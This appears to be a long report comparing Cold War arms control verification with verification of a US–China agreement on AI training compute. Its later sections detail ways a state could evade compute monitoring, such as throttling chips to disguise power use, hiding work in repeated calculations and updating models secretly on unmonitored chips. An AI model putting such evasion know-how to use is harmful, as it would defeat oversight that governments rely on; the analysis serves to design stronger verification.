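The theory is persuasive about why the two sides chose these inspections. It is less conclusive about why they reached a deal in 1987, because other things had also changed since the early 1980s. The United States had put its own medium-range missiles in Europe, so Moscow had something to gain from a ban, and Gorbachev had come to power wanting better relations. New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives more weight to domestic politics, including changes of leadership, in creating openings for arms control. If this is right, even a perfect CargoScan for AI might not lead to an agreement until a Chinese leader was willing to overrule the security services.

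### The treaty's collapse

The right to inspect ended in May 2001, and each side then relied on satellites and other intelligence. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The treaty allowed tests beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and tests at shorter ranges from a mobile launcher. American officials think Russia tested the same missile both ways to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

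Russia denied this and accused the United States of violations of its own, including placing missile defence launchers in Europe that could also fire cruise missiles. It had also complained for years that the treaty stopped it from having weapons that neighbours such as China were free to build. By 2017 Russia had deployed the missile, and in August 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

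More years of inspections might not have helped, because inspectors could visit only listed sites and each test looked legal on its own. American intelligence discovered the violation before Russia deployed the missile, but three years of accusations did not stop the deployment.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Data centres pose much the same problem as Votkinsk. Satellites can find a large one, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An inspector with full access could tell which, but would also see valuable code and perhaps military work. An AI equivalent of CargoScan would need to show whether the chips had done a forbidden training run while revealing as little else as possible.

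China might refuse broad inspections even if it had nothing to hide. Iraq did this before the 2003 war. Saddam Hussein had ended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but he still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain that the sites they wanted to see included his palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him. Washington took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons. Using international inspectors did not solve the problem, because the CIA had infiltrated their teams.

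The American refusal to accept inspections "anytime, anywhere" is also relevant to AI because the United States leads in AI models, so its laboratories may have more to lose from inspection than Chinese ones. A Chinese inspector who learned a better training method might be able to explain it to colleagues in an afternoon, whereas a Soviet engineer who learned something about a stealth aircraft would still have needed years and a factory to copy it. Plan A largely avoids this problem by publishing the methods.

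### Where it fails

The INF Treaty banned a class of weapons with no civilian use, so a single SS-20 found anywhere would prove a violation. An AI agreement would leave millions of chips in legal use, and inspectors would have to check what people did with them, which is the problem behind Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone". However, Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that AI's commercial origins have made some of its standards and testing practices public, which makes them easier to write into an agreement than those of a secret weapons programme.

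Successful cheating could also matter far more with superintelligence than with missiles. In 1987 each superpower kept thousands of long-range warheads, so a few dozen hidden SS-20s would hardly have changed the balance between them. A hidden superintelligence might give its owner a lasting advantage, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that there may be no parity on which to base restraint. In the earlier example with λ at 10%, doubling G from 50 to 100 raises the required chance of detection from 33% to 89%. But if both governments also feared losing control of a superintelligence, the deal would be worth more to them. Doubling S from 10 to 20 as well would lower the required chance to 39%.

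Waiting may also make AI harder to inspect. Seismologists' instruments improved while the Earth stayed the same, so a test ban became easier to verify after a few years' wait. A delay that gave engineers time to perfect AI monitoring equipment would also give a potential cheat better algorithms.

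## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the advantage of secrecy

Unlike the INF Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 made no provision for inspectors. The Soviet Union violated it from the day it came into force, and Russia inherited the programme. The Soviet violation is the clearest case of a closed state cheating on an arms control treaty.

### A treaty without inspectors

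President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the two governments cut the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. Both governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

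At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes much of this decision to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov saw that military money could help it catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully fund one weapon. The ambitions of scientists and generals therefore probably contributed to the decision to cheat, and models of two rational states leave out such ambitions.

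Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian biotechnology. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, writes that it had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 employees at its height, and that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. The Ministry of Defence probably employed another 15,000 people at its own sites. Leitenberg's count is lower, at 40 to 50 facilities across several ministries, partly because Davis includes workshops and garages. The programme was more secret than the Soviet nuclear programme because the convention had made it illegal.

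### The outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk. The bacteria had escaped from a military plant after maintenance workers failed to replace a filter. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) says the first report abroad appeared six months later, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés. As more reports followed, American analysts went back to their satellite pictures and intercepts from the spring, which nobody had known to check for signs of an outbreak. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister.

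The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review its case, and he was sceptical. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. The US government had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators eventually found no good evidence for that, which probably made the anthrax charge easier to doubt. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

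He could not visit Sverdlovsk until 1992. His team then found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the military plant, and published the result in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). The Soviet government had kept the cause of a deadly accident in dispute for thirteen years.

### The defectors and the admission

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

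Kremlin documents published by Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show that in January 1990 the Soviet Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West a little more about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before, and the Foreign Ministry backed down. The American and British ambassadors protested in May. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured the US secretary of state that his country had no biological weapons. Western experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious.

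Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, privately admitted the violation to President Bush in February 1992. Another senior Biopreparat official, Ken Alibek, defected that year. In September a Russian deputy foreign minister said publicly that banned activities had continued until March 1992, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. By that account, the violation continued for seventeen years after the convention came into force.

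Even then, Russia did not open all its sites. The State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) sets out an agreement that allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with sampling and interviews, but left military sites to a working group. By April 1994 British and American experts had visited five non-military sites, according to Hansard (1994), the record of the British parliament. The talks on military sites collapsed in 1996, and Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three Russian Ministry of Defence laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

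### Why a closed state can hide more

Soviet newspapers did not investigate the deaths in Sverdlovsk until 1990, after Gorbachev had loosened control of the press. The Soviet Union also had no independent legislature that could question Biopreparat's spending. In the United States, Congress has to approve military spending, which produces written records. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals cited Pentagon appropriations documents from 1963 and 1970 when they accused the United States of research on new biological weapons. American analysts had no comparable documents on Soviet spending.

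The Communist Party controlled appointments in scientific institutes, from the director down to the librarian, so it could use civilian institutes as cover for a weapons programme with little risk that a director would refuse. An American company that received such an order could go to court, and its employees could talk to reporters or members of Congress. A Soviet scientist who spoke out could expect punishment, and Pasechnik and Alibek both left the country before they revealed what they knew.

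Secrecy also misled the country's leaders. Leitenberg finds that Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev, although documents show he knew about the programme when he denied it to Western leaders. Yeltsin, who was party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, believed that the KGB and the armed forces had lied to him about the outbreak. A closed state may therefore break an agreement that its leader meant to keep.

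The online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* applies the argument to AI. One participant expects the world to hear less about accidents and reckless decisions in China than in the United States, which has a free press, courts and many non-profit organisations. Another answers that leading laboratories publish little wherever they are, so they are "equally opaque". That may be true of what companies choose to publish, but employees, judges and legislators can also make information public against a company's wishes.

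### How likely detection has to be

Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem since the early 1960s, when American–Soviet arms control led them to develop "inspection games", according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015). A simple version shows how much difference secrecy makes. Consider a state whose rival is keeping an agreement. As before, R is the value of mutual compliance and T of cheating alone. Let C be what the state gets if it cheats and the rival catches it in time to respond, and let d be the chance of that. Cheating is then worth dC + (1 − d)T on average, and when R exceeds C, the state does at least as well by complying if

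d ≥ (T − R) / (T − C).

Suppose, for illustration, that R is 10, T is 15 and C is 0. The threshold is then a one-in-three chance of detection. A closed state with a 20% chance of detection expects 12 from cheating and 10 from complying, so it cheats. An open state with an 80% chance of detection expects only 3 from cheating, so it complies.

An open state might still cheat if it had more to gain. If T is 40, the threshold rises to 75%, so an open state with a 70% chance of detection would expect 12 from cheating, the same as the closed state in the first example. The asymmetry argument concerns only d, but a state's temptation also depends on T and C.

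For AI, T also depends on the shared risk of catastrophe, which *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) weighs against the cheater's better chance of winning. If fear of losing control lowered T from 15 to 12, the threshold would fall to 17%, so even the closed state, with its 20% chance of detection, would comply.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same condition to a US–China pause in AI development. In one example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that thought a hidden superintelligence would be a disaster would want a much higher chance of detection, even if the other side had no rational motive to cheat.

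### Detection in time

In Gan's example, a country that is six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has paused, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. Monitors therefore have to detect a secret programme within those twelve months. To have a 32% chance of doing so, they would need an average detection time of about 31 months.

After its expansion, the Soviet programme ran for almost eighteen years before Pasechnik exposed it. If such defections occurred randomly at that rate, the chance of one in any given year would be about 5%. A single case can't establish a rate, and the reports from Sverdlovsk had raised suspicions much earlier. Still, waiting for a defector to expose cheating would probably be far too slow for AI.

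The time available would also shrink as compute grew during the pause. In Gan's example, the time needed to catch up falls from twelve months at the start of the pause to under six after two years. Monitoring would then have to work about twice as fast to deter cheating equally well.

### What happens after detection

The formula also assumes that a state caught cheating will suffer for it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers detection but leaves open how other states would respond. The Soviet case shows how much that response matters. After Pasechnik's defection, the American and British governments knew about the programme but mostly complained in private. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when they pressed Soviet leaders to close it, without success. At the time, they needed Gorbachev's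 cooperation on Germany and nuclear arms, and he was losing power at home.

If C in the first example rises from 0 to 8, the threshold rises from 33% to 71%. If C reaches 10, a cheater loses nothing even when detection is certain. The Soviet Union may have been close to this position. The United States had given up its own biological weapons before the treaty and saw little military use for them, so a threat to resume production would have been weak.

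A threat to resume AI development would be much more credible. In Gan's model, a country that catches the other cheating restarts its own programme, and the cheat then has to compete in the race it had hoped to win secretly. But this works only if the country can restart quickly, and each month it spends deciding what the evidence means leaves it less time to respond. Disputes over evidence can take years to settle, as when Washington and Moscow argued about Sverdlovsk for more than a decade.

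### Secret projects in open states

Open states have also hidden very large projects. The United States kept the Manhattan Project from its own public and most of Congress, though it did so during a world war. Soviet spies still learned a great deal about the project, and the rival's knowledge is what matters for an arms control treaty.

Weimar Germany was a democracy, but it secretly violated the Treaty of Versailles by building and testing weapons in the 1920s and early 1930s. It did this in the Soviet Union, as the Hoover Institution points out, so an open state benefited from a closed state's secrecy. An AI agreement would have the same loophole if it covered data centres in the United States but not those that American companies rent in countries with fewer reporters and weaker courts.

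Agencies of an open government can also hide things from each other. After Nixon's 1969 decision, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the messages may have led the Soviet Union to increase its production of anthrax weapons. Leitenberg concluded in 2014 that the messages did not affect the Soviet decision to break the convention.

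These examples show that openness does not guarantee compliance, but they are weaker evidence that open states can cheat as easily as closed ones. The Manhattan Project broke no treaty, and the FBI and the Army were concealing a deception about a weapons programme that had already ended. None of them matches the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and violated a treaty in peacetime for seventeen years.

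Openness also reassured Moscow less than one might expect. Journalists watched the United States destroy its biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer research laboratory, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB continued to tell Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was cheating. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services knew this was untrue but did not necessarily say so. American openness would similarly reassure Chinese leaders only if their own agencies honestly reported what they saw.

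### Leaks from closed states

SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, written in the mid-1980s, judged that people exaggerated the intelligence problems created by closed societies. It quoted William Colby, a former CIA director, as saying that the United States had learned to see through Soviet secrecy about weapons and forces. This was reasonable for missiles, which satellites could count. But Western intelligence was then greatly underestimating the Soviet biological weapons programme, which looked from outside like a medical industry.

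Part of the failure was that Western governments had stopped looking. According to Davis, they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved experts to other work after 1972. Inspection games help explain why. Inspecting costs money, so an inspector who is confident that the other side is complying will want to stop, which makes cheating attractive again. In the typical solution, the inspector inspects only some of the time and the other side sometimes cheats.

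How well leaks and satellites would expose a secret AI programme depends on whether it would more closely resemble a missile force or a network of medical institutes. A programme hidden in ordinary commercial data centres could look as innocent from outside as Biopreparat did.

### China's reasons to fear American cheating

The United States has far more compute than China, so a secret American advance could produce a decisive lead sooner than a Chinese one. That would make T higher for the United States. C might be higher too, since the United States, if caught cheating, would only have to return to a race it expected to win. If T is 40 and C is 5, deterrence requires an 86% chance of detection. Beijing could reasonably ask for extensive inspections even if it accepted that the American press would probably uncover most secret programmes.

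Another argument is that the weaker country would be more tempted to cheat, because an agreement would preserve its disadvantage. Suppose the leader in Gan's model expects to control 55% of the future after a race, the follower expects to control 45%, and a mutual pause preserves these shares. The follower then complies only if its chance of being caught is at least 38%, while a 25% chance is enough to deter the leader.

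Gan's model gives both countries the same payoff from a successful secret advance. If the leader, the country with more compute, could gain much more than the follower, it might instead be the one more tempted to cheat. Gan also finds that if twelve months of secret work at full speed would be enough for the leader to win, the leader becomes harder to deter than the follower as compute grows, and the two countries can sustain a pause for only about twelve months instead of nineteen.

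### Equal visibility or enough visibility

Inspection does not have to make the two countries equally visible. Suppose the closed state has a 20% chance of detection and a T of 15, and the open state has a 70% chance and a T of 40. If inspectors caught one in six of the secret programmes that would otherwise escape detection, the chance of detection would rise to 33% for the closed state and 75% for the open one, which is exactly the threshold for each.

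To make the closed state as visible as the open one, inspectors would have to detect more than two thirds of the programmes that would otherwise be missed. They would need much more intrusive access, which could expose military secrets and make the closed state less willing to sign.

Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of 1955 shows why equal visibility can be unfair. The United States and the Soviet Union would have let each other's aircraft photograph their territory and exchanged blueprints of their military establishments. But the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked good information on where to aim them. SIPRI therefore argued that such an arrangement could endanger the weaker party. A complete map of Chinese data centres could similarly help the United States plan sabotage.

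*Verification and risk in arms control* proposes judging whether a treaty is verifiable enough by comparing the threat from undetected cheating with the threat from unrestrained military activity. This is a sensible test for AI too, but neither government would know the other's threshold, and each would have to guess how much the other hoped to gain. The US Senate might also demand more inspection than was needed to deter China, since senators have often focused on verification when voting on treaties.

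Governments can raise the chance of detection without opening every site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. The Soviet case supports this, because insiders revealed far more than satellites did. But interviews in a closed state are useful only if employees can speak safely, perhaps by meeting inspectors abroad with their families. Inspectors also need access to the employees who would know about a violation. The 1992 agreement promised interviews at civilian laboratories while the military ones stayed closed. An AI agreement limited to commercial data centres would leave the same gap.

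## Monitoring large AI training runs

Daley asks what it would take to detect a secret training run on chips that also do ordinary commercial work. In his deliberately demanding test case, the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and neither may carry one out unless the other can monitor it.

This deal would give each country warning of what the other was about to do, while leaving both free to build more capable models. Daley thinks both would want such a deal only if neither expected a short lead to become permanent, because a country that expected a decisive advantage would lose by announcing it. A ceiling like Plan A's would require more restraint but the same monitoring, since nobody can enforce a limit on training runs without measuring them.

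Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and a Chinese company declares a run of 10²⁶ on 50,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips work at 40% of their top speed, the run passes the threshold after about six days and finishes after 58. American monitors would want to know whether the run is what the company says it is, whether the company is secretly doing a second run on its other chips, and whether China has undeclared chips.

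Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check whether states are complying with an agreement: security features inside the chips, devices that copy network traffic, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think any one of these could verify compliance if fully developed, but they expect that states could get around the chip features and the network devices until engineers make substantial progress.

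### Chip records and chip location

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that chips are easy to count and hard to hide in large numbers, and that suppliers can withhold them.

Factory records would show how many chips each country should have. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip there and follow it to its data centre, and owners would report every later sale to a registry. Governments could probably prevent secret production for years by also tracking the specialised machines these plants need. Older chips are harder to trace because millions were already in use by 2024 and nobody had kept a central record of them.

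In the example, the Americans would learn from the registry how many chips the Chinese company owns besides the 50,000 in the declared run. They would also learn how much computing power China could mobilise in a crisis and where its supply is weakest. They would not learn from it about any unregistered chips, or what the registered ones were doing.

Servers at known locations could also check where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This reveals little more than the chip's general area. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracts the key can make another computer reply in its place. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would stay secret from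 a state that has the chip. Satellite navigation would be more precise, but it is easy to fake and the chips would need antennas.

### Satellites, electricity and inspectors

Satellite monitoring is already in use and requires nobody's consent. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger shows how much analysts can learn from cooling equipment on a roof. But Scher and Thiergart warn that analysts are unlikely to be able to tell AI data centres from other data centres in satellite images, and may not always be able to tell them from other industrial buildings. Infrared images can add evidence that a building is in use, because constantly running chips keep it at a steady temperature.

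Electricity use is another sign of a large training run. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so the run in the example would need about 65. They cite an estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world use more than 10 megawatts. But a state could avoid the public grid by generating its own power, and some naval reactors produce enough. This sign also gets weaker as chips become more efficient. If the work chips do per watt keeps growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year, the same run will need only about 16 megawatts three years later.

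Inspectors at the site could count the chips, check their identities and install cameras. They could also watch the gates, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk, to make sure no chips came or went unrecorded. They could look for undeclared chips by comparing the building's power use with what the declared chips should need, although a mix of old and new chips would make this difficult.

Cankaya sets out more detailed rules in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Monitors would continuously watch the perimeter, the cables of their own equipment, everyone who enters and every device those people touch. They would also listen for radio signals and sounds that might carry data out of the building. They would inspect other parts at random, sometimes taking them to a laboratory. Neither country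 would trust a complex chip made by the other, even after inspecting it.

Such inspections reveal a site's layout, equipment and security, and possibly other secret work in the same building. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments to keep AI data centres away from military bases. Even if inspectors count every chip, they will not know what the chips are computing.

The quickest way to monitor large training runs is to use human inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees and read internal messages, code and records of experiments, but not change anything. Most of the companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of experiments, so the inspectors would need no new technology.

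The article concedes that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argues that spies can steal them anyway. That is a reasonable answer for a company's training methods, but it is much less persuasive if the company also works for its country's armed forces. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see code could live at the site and have little contact with home until the secrets are out of date, which might take months or a couple of years.

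### Checking the declared run

Workload verification is meant to show what chips have been used for without revealing all the data or code. During a training run, the company regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and records the training data, settings and random numbers used. It computes a hash of each record, a short string that would change if anyone altered the record. The Americans receive only the hashes.

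Later, inspectors pick a stretch of the run at random. The company feeds the records for that stretch into a secure computer, which checks them against the hashes. If the company has altered the records, they will no longer match. The computer then repeats that part of the training. If it reaches the same next checkpoint as the company, that stretch happened as declared.

Only a small sample is necessary. If a fraction p of the records is false and the monitors check n of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is

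1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If 0.1% are false, 300 checks have only a 26% chance, and it takes 3,000 to reach 95%. The number of checks needed depends on how small a violation the monitors want to catch, not on the size of the data centre. These figures assume that a check always recognises a false record.

Providing a secure computer for the checks is harder than working out the mathematics. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Cankaya proposes running the checks inside the monitored building, so that confidential data never leaves it. At least three small clusters of computers would do the same work, one trusted by each government and one by a third party. They would release a verdict only if their results matched, and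 simple glass splitters in the cables would let both governments see everything that came out.

Cankaya chose this arrangement because rivals are unlikely to build a complex chip that both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to make electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

The repeated calculation must also match the original exactly. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order changes the result slightly. Cankaya has shown with a small model that another computer can reproduce the rounding if the company records which chips and software it used and how many requests it processed together. The method is still a proof of concept.

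If everything worked, the Americans would learn little more than whether the log's entries were true. They would still not know about work the company had left out.

### Checking the other chips

Suppose the site has another 30,000 H100-equivalents, which the company says are serving customers. Over the same 58 days, those chips could perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the threshold. To rule out a second large run, monitors would have to account for at least five sixths of that capacity.

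A company could also hide extra work within the declared run. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run needs 10²⁵ operations but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the company falsely claimed the same proportion of repeated work in a run that needs 10²⁶ operations, it could hide up to 5 × 10²⁵, again well above the threshold.

Sensors that measure power use are cheap and reveal little sensitive information, but a government can fool them. Training might use 40% of a chip's capacity on average and serving customers 20%. A government could make training look like serving customers by running it at 20%, which would take twice as long. An outside reviewer who assessed Plan A's methods in July 2026 asked an AI model to train a small neural network so that the chip's power use traced the outline of a reclining man. The model did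 this fairly well, and the training still worked.

Monitors could also restrict communication between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge updates to its weights, while chips that serve customers send out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections outside it. Monitors could do this with existing equipment and without seeing any code, although the limits might also block legitimate services that handle video.

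Plan A similarly proposes removing the network that connects racks of chips for training and leaving the one that carries customers' requests. The July reviewer estimated that the remaining network was about a quarter as fast, so removing the training network would not slow training much unless monitors also capped the remaining one. With a cap of 10 megabytes a second for each rack, sending a full update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours.

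But developers can already train with smaller, less frequent updates, and have trained a model with 72 billion weights this way. The reviewer extrapolated from that model and estimated that the cap might slow training only about tenfold. The reviewer had hoped for a thousandfold slowdown, on the optimistic assumption that only 0.1% of the world's compute would escape monitoring. The tenfold figure is very uncertain because nobody has tried such training at the scale of the leading models.

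The limits are even weaker against reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of this training consists of running the model, which the limits allow. A developer could generate the model's attempts on monitored chips, using perhaps 95% of its compute, and secretly update the model on the other 5%. The post concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective.

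Monitors could interrupt such schemes by periodically wiping the chips' memory and reloading only approved models. In a first test, engineers took about 24 hours to provably wipe one rack, and more than 100 terabytes of storage remained unwiped. They spent most of that time on the storage drives, and Cankaya expects wiping the faster memory to take tens of minutes.

The most thorough check is to record the data entering and leaving each group of chips and rerun some of the computations. Cankaya's version uses network taps, which copy traffic and are already used by stock exchanges and telephone companies. The taps would send the Americans only hashes of the data, and the company would keep the data itself for random checks. If the checking computers could rerun one computation in a thousand, a cheating company could expect to run about a thousand illicit computations before being caught.

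The July reviewer found a gap in this plan. The checking computers can confirm that a program ran as declared, but nobody had yet shown how they could reliably tell whether a disguised program was training a model or serving customers. The reviewer thought this problem was probably solvable. A recent proposal by Reuter and colleagues avoids it by showing that the work consists of many separate computations, each too small to be part of a large training run. The reviewer had not yet determined whether the proposal succeeds.

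Repeating the work to check it could also leak secrets if the Americans controlled the checking computers. Limiting hidden signals to 1,000 bits a second would protect the weights well, since a model with a trillion weights would take about 250 years to leak. The limit would do much less to protect a new training method, because ten kilobytes of notes describing it could leak in 80 seconds.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography, would avoid this problem by letting a company prove that it ran an approved program without revealing the program's secrets. In the July reviewer's experiments with tiny models, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation. The reviewer argued that random sampling might still make the method practical, because the company would have to produce proofs for only about one in a billion of the words or word fragments its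 models generated. But a cheat could then expect to smuggle out tens of terabytes of data before being caught, and cryptographers warned that the proofs would require much more computation for long conversations.

Cankaya's targets are for all the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors, and to be ready to install within weeks or months. Cankaya's taps need a filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic, and nobody has yet built one with fixed circuits that a hacker could not reprogram. The taps are easiest to use on chips that run models for customers, because training sends far more data between chips.

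### Hardware-enabled guarantees

The methods described so far add monitoring to ordinary chips. A hardware-enabled guarantee would make the hardware enforce the rules. In one design, engineers put a small secure processor next to each AI chip and seal both in a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could count the chip's operations, compare the chip's memory with the declared log or restrict which other chips it can communicate with. An international authority could update the rules without replacing the hardware.

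If the boxes were good enough, monitors would not need to know where the chips were. The processor might report only that a chip had followed the rules, so the boxes could reveal very little. But both governments would have to be sure that nobody had built a secret weakness into the processor or the box. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip during manufacture in ways almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

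Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years. Building the guarantees into new AI chips would take two to five years, including the time for the new chips to replace enough of the old ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* also estimates that new features inside chips would take several years, but says devices outside them might need only several months of focused work. The July reviewer, however, saw little progress on the sealed boxes since researchers proposed them.

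Some leading chips already have a more limited feature called confidential computing, which protects a program's data from the machine's owner and lets the chip prove what code it is running. Attackers have repeatedly broken such protections. China might also fear that Nvidia would give an American data centre the secret keys needed to forge the proofs.

Researchers at MIRI disagree about what to build first. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends early research on secure chips, because states may be able to fool indirect methods. Cankaya would give very low priority to any general-purpose or AI chip that both rivals must trust, and would instead rely on several simple devices that check each other. Cankaya's approach looks better for an agreement in the next year or two, because it could use existing chips.

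### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal things that no sensor measures, such as an order to keep two sets of logs. Scher and Thiergart propose interviewing AI staff in neutral places and setting up reporting channels that work even under heavy state surveillance, with asylum for those who use them. A witness might also reveal trade or military secrets, so Baker and colleagues would let whistleblowers report only on narrow subjects and would keep their reports from the public.

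These methods need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues think it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore advises against making an agreement depend on personnel alone.

A closed state has an advantage when monitoring depends on whistleblowers, because its engineers take a greater risk by speaking out. It lacks that advantage when monitors check hashes, since a false log would fail the same mathematical test in either country. Good monitoring of declared data centres would therefore remove much of the advantage of secrecy inside them, and a government that wanted to cheat would have more reason to do it elsewhere.

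### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart rated the methods and estimated how long each would take to design and put in place. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably do it in a year.

| Method | Present state | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and owners | Proposed | High | Under 1 year |
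| Locating chips by timing their replies | Proposed | High | 2–4 years |
| Satellite pictures | In use | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Proposed | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of gates | Used for missiles | High | Under 2 years |
| Detailed logs of training runs | Proposed | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on communication between chips | Proposed | High | Under 1 year |
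| Repeating samples of the work | Prototypes | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposed | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Used in other fields | High | Under 1 year |

The estimates date from 2024, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. The estimates also assume political will comparable to that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without it, even a registry could take much longer than a year.

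*Verification for International AI Governance* similarly concludes that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. That conclusion takes into account rapid progress in algorithms, training spread across many small data centres, and military uses that governments want to keep secret. The report also finds that countries could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common goal, which favours a joint laboratory over separate national ones.

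Compute measures only the size of a training run. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in two years, and a fixed threshold would miss it. Models can also become more capable by using more compute on each answer, with no new training run to declare. Daley accepts that the threshold can work only for a while and that the parties would have to keep changing what they monitor.

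### Why dual-use technology is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe assess a technology by how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how deeply it is built into the rest of the economy. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Daley illustrates the two criteria with their comparison of missiles and biological weapons. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian purpose, so a satellite can find it and inspectors need not visit ordinary factories. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors have to look closely to know which, and they may see valuable commercial processes in doing so.

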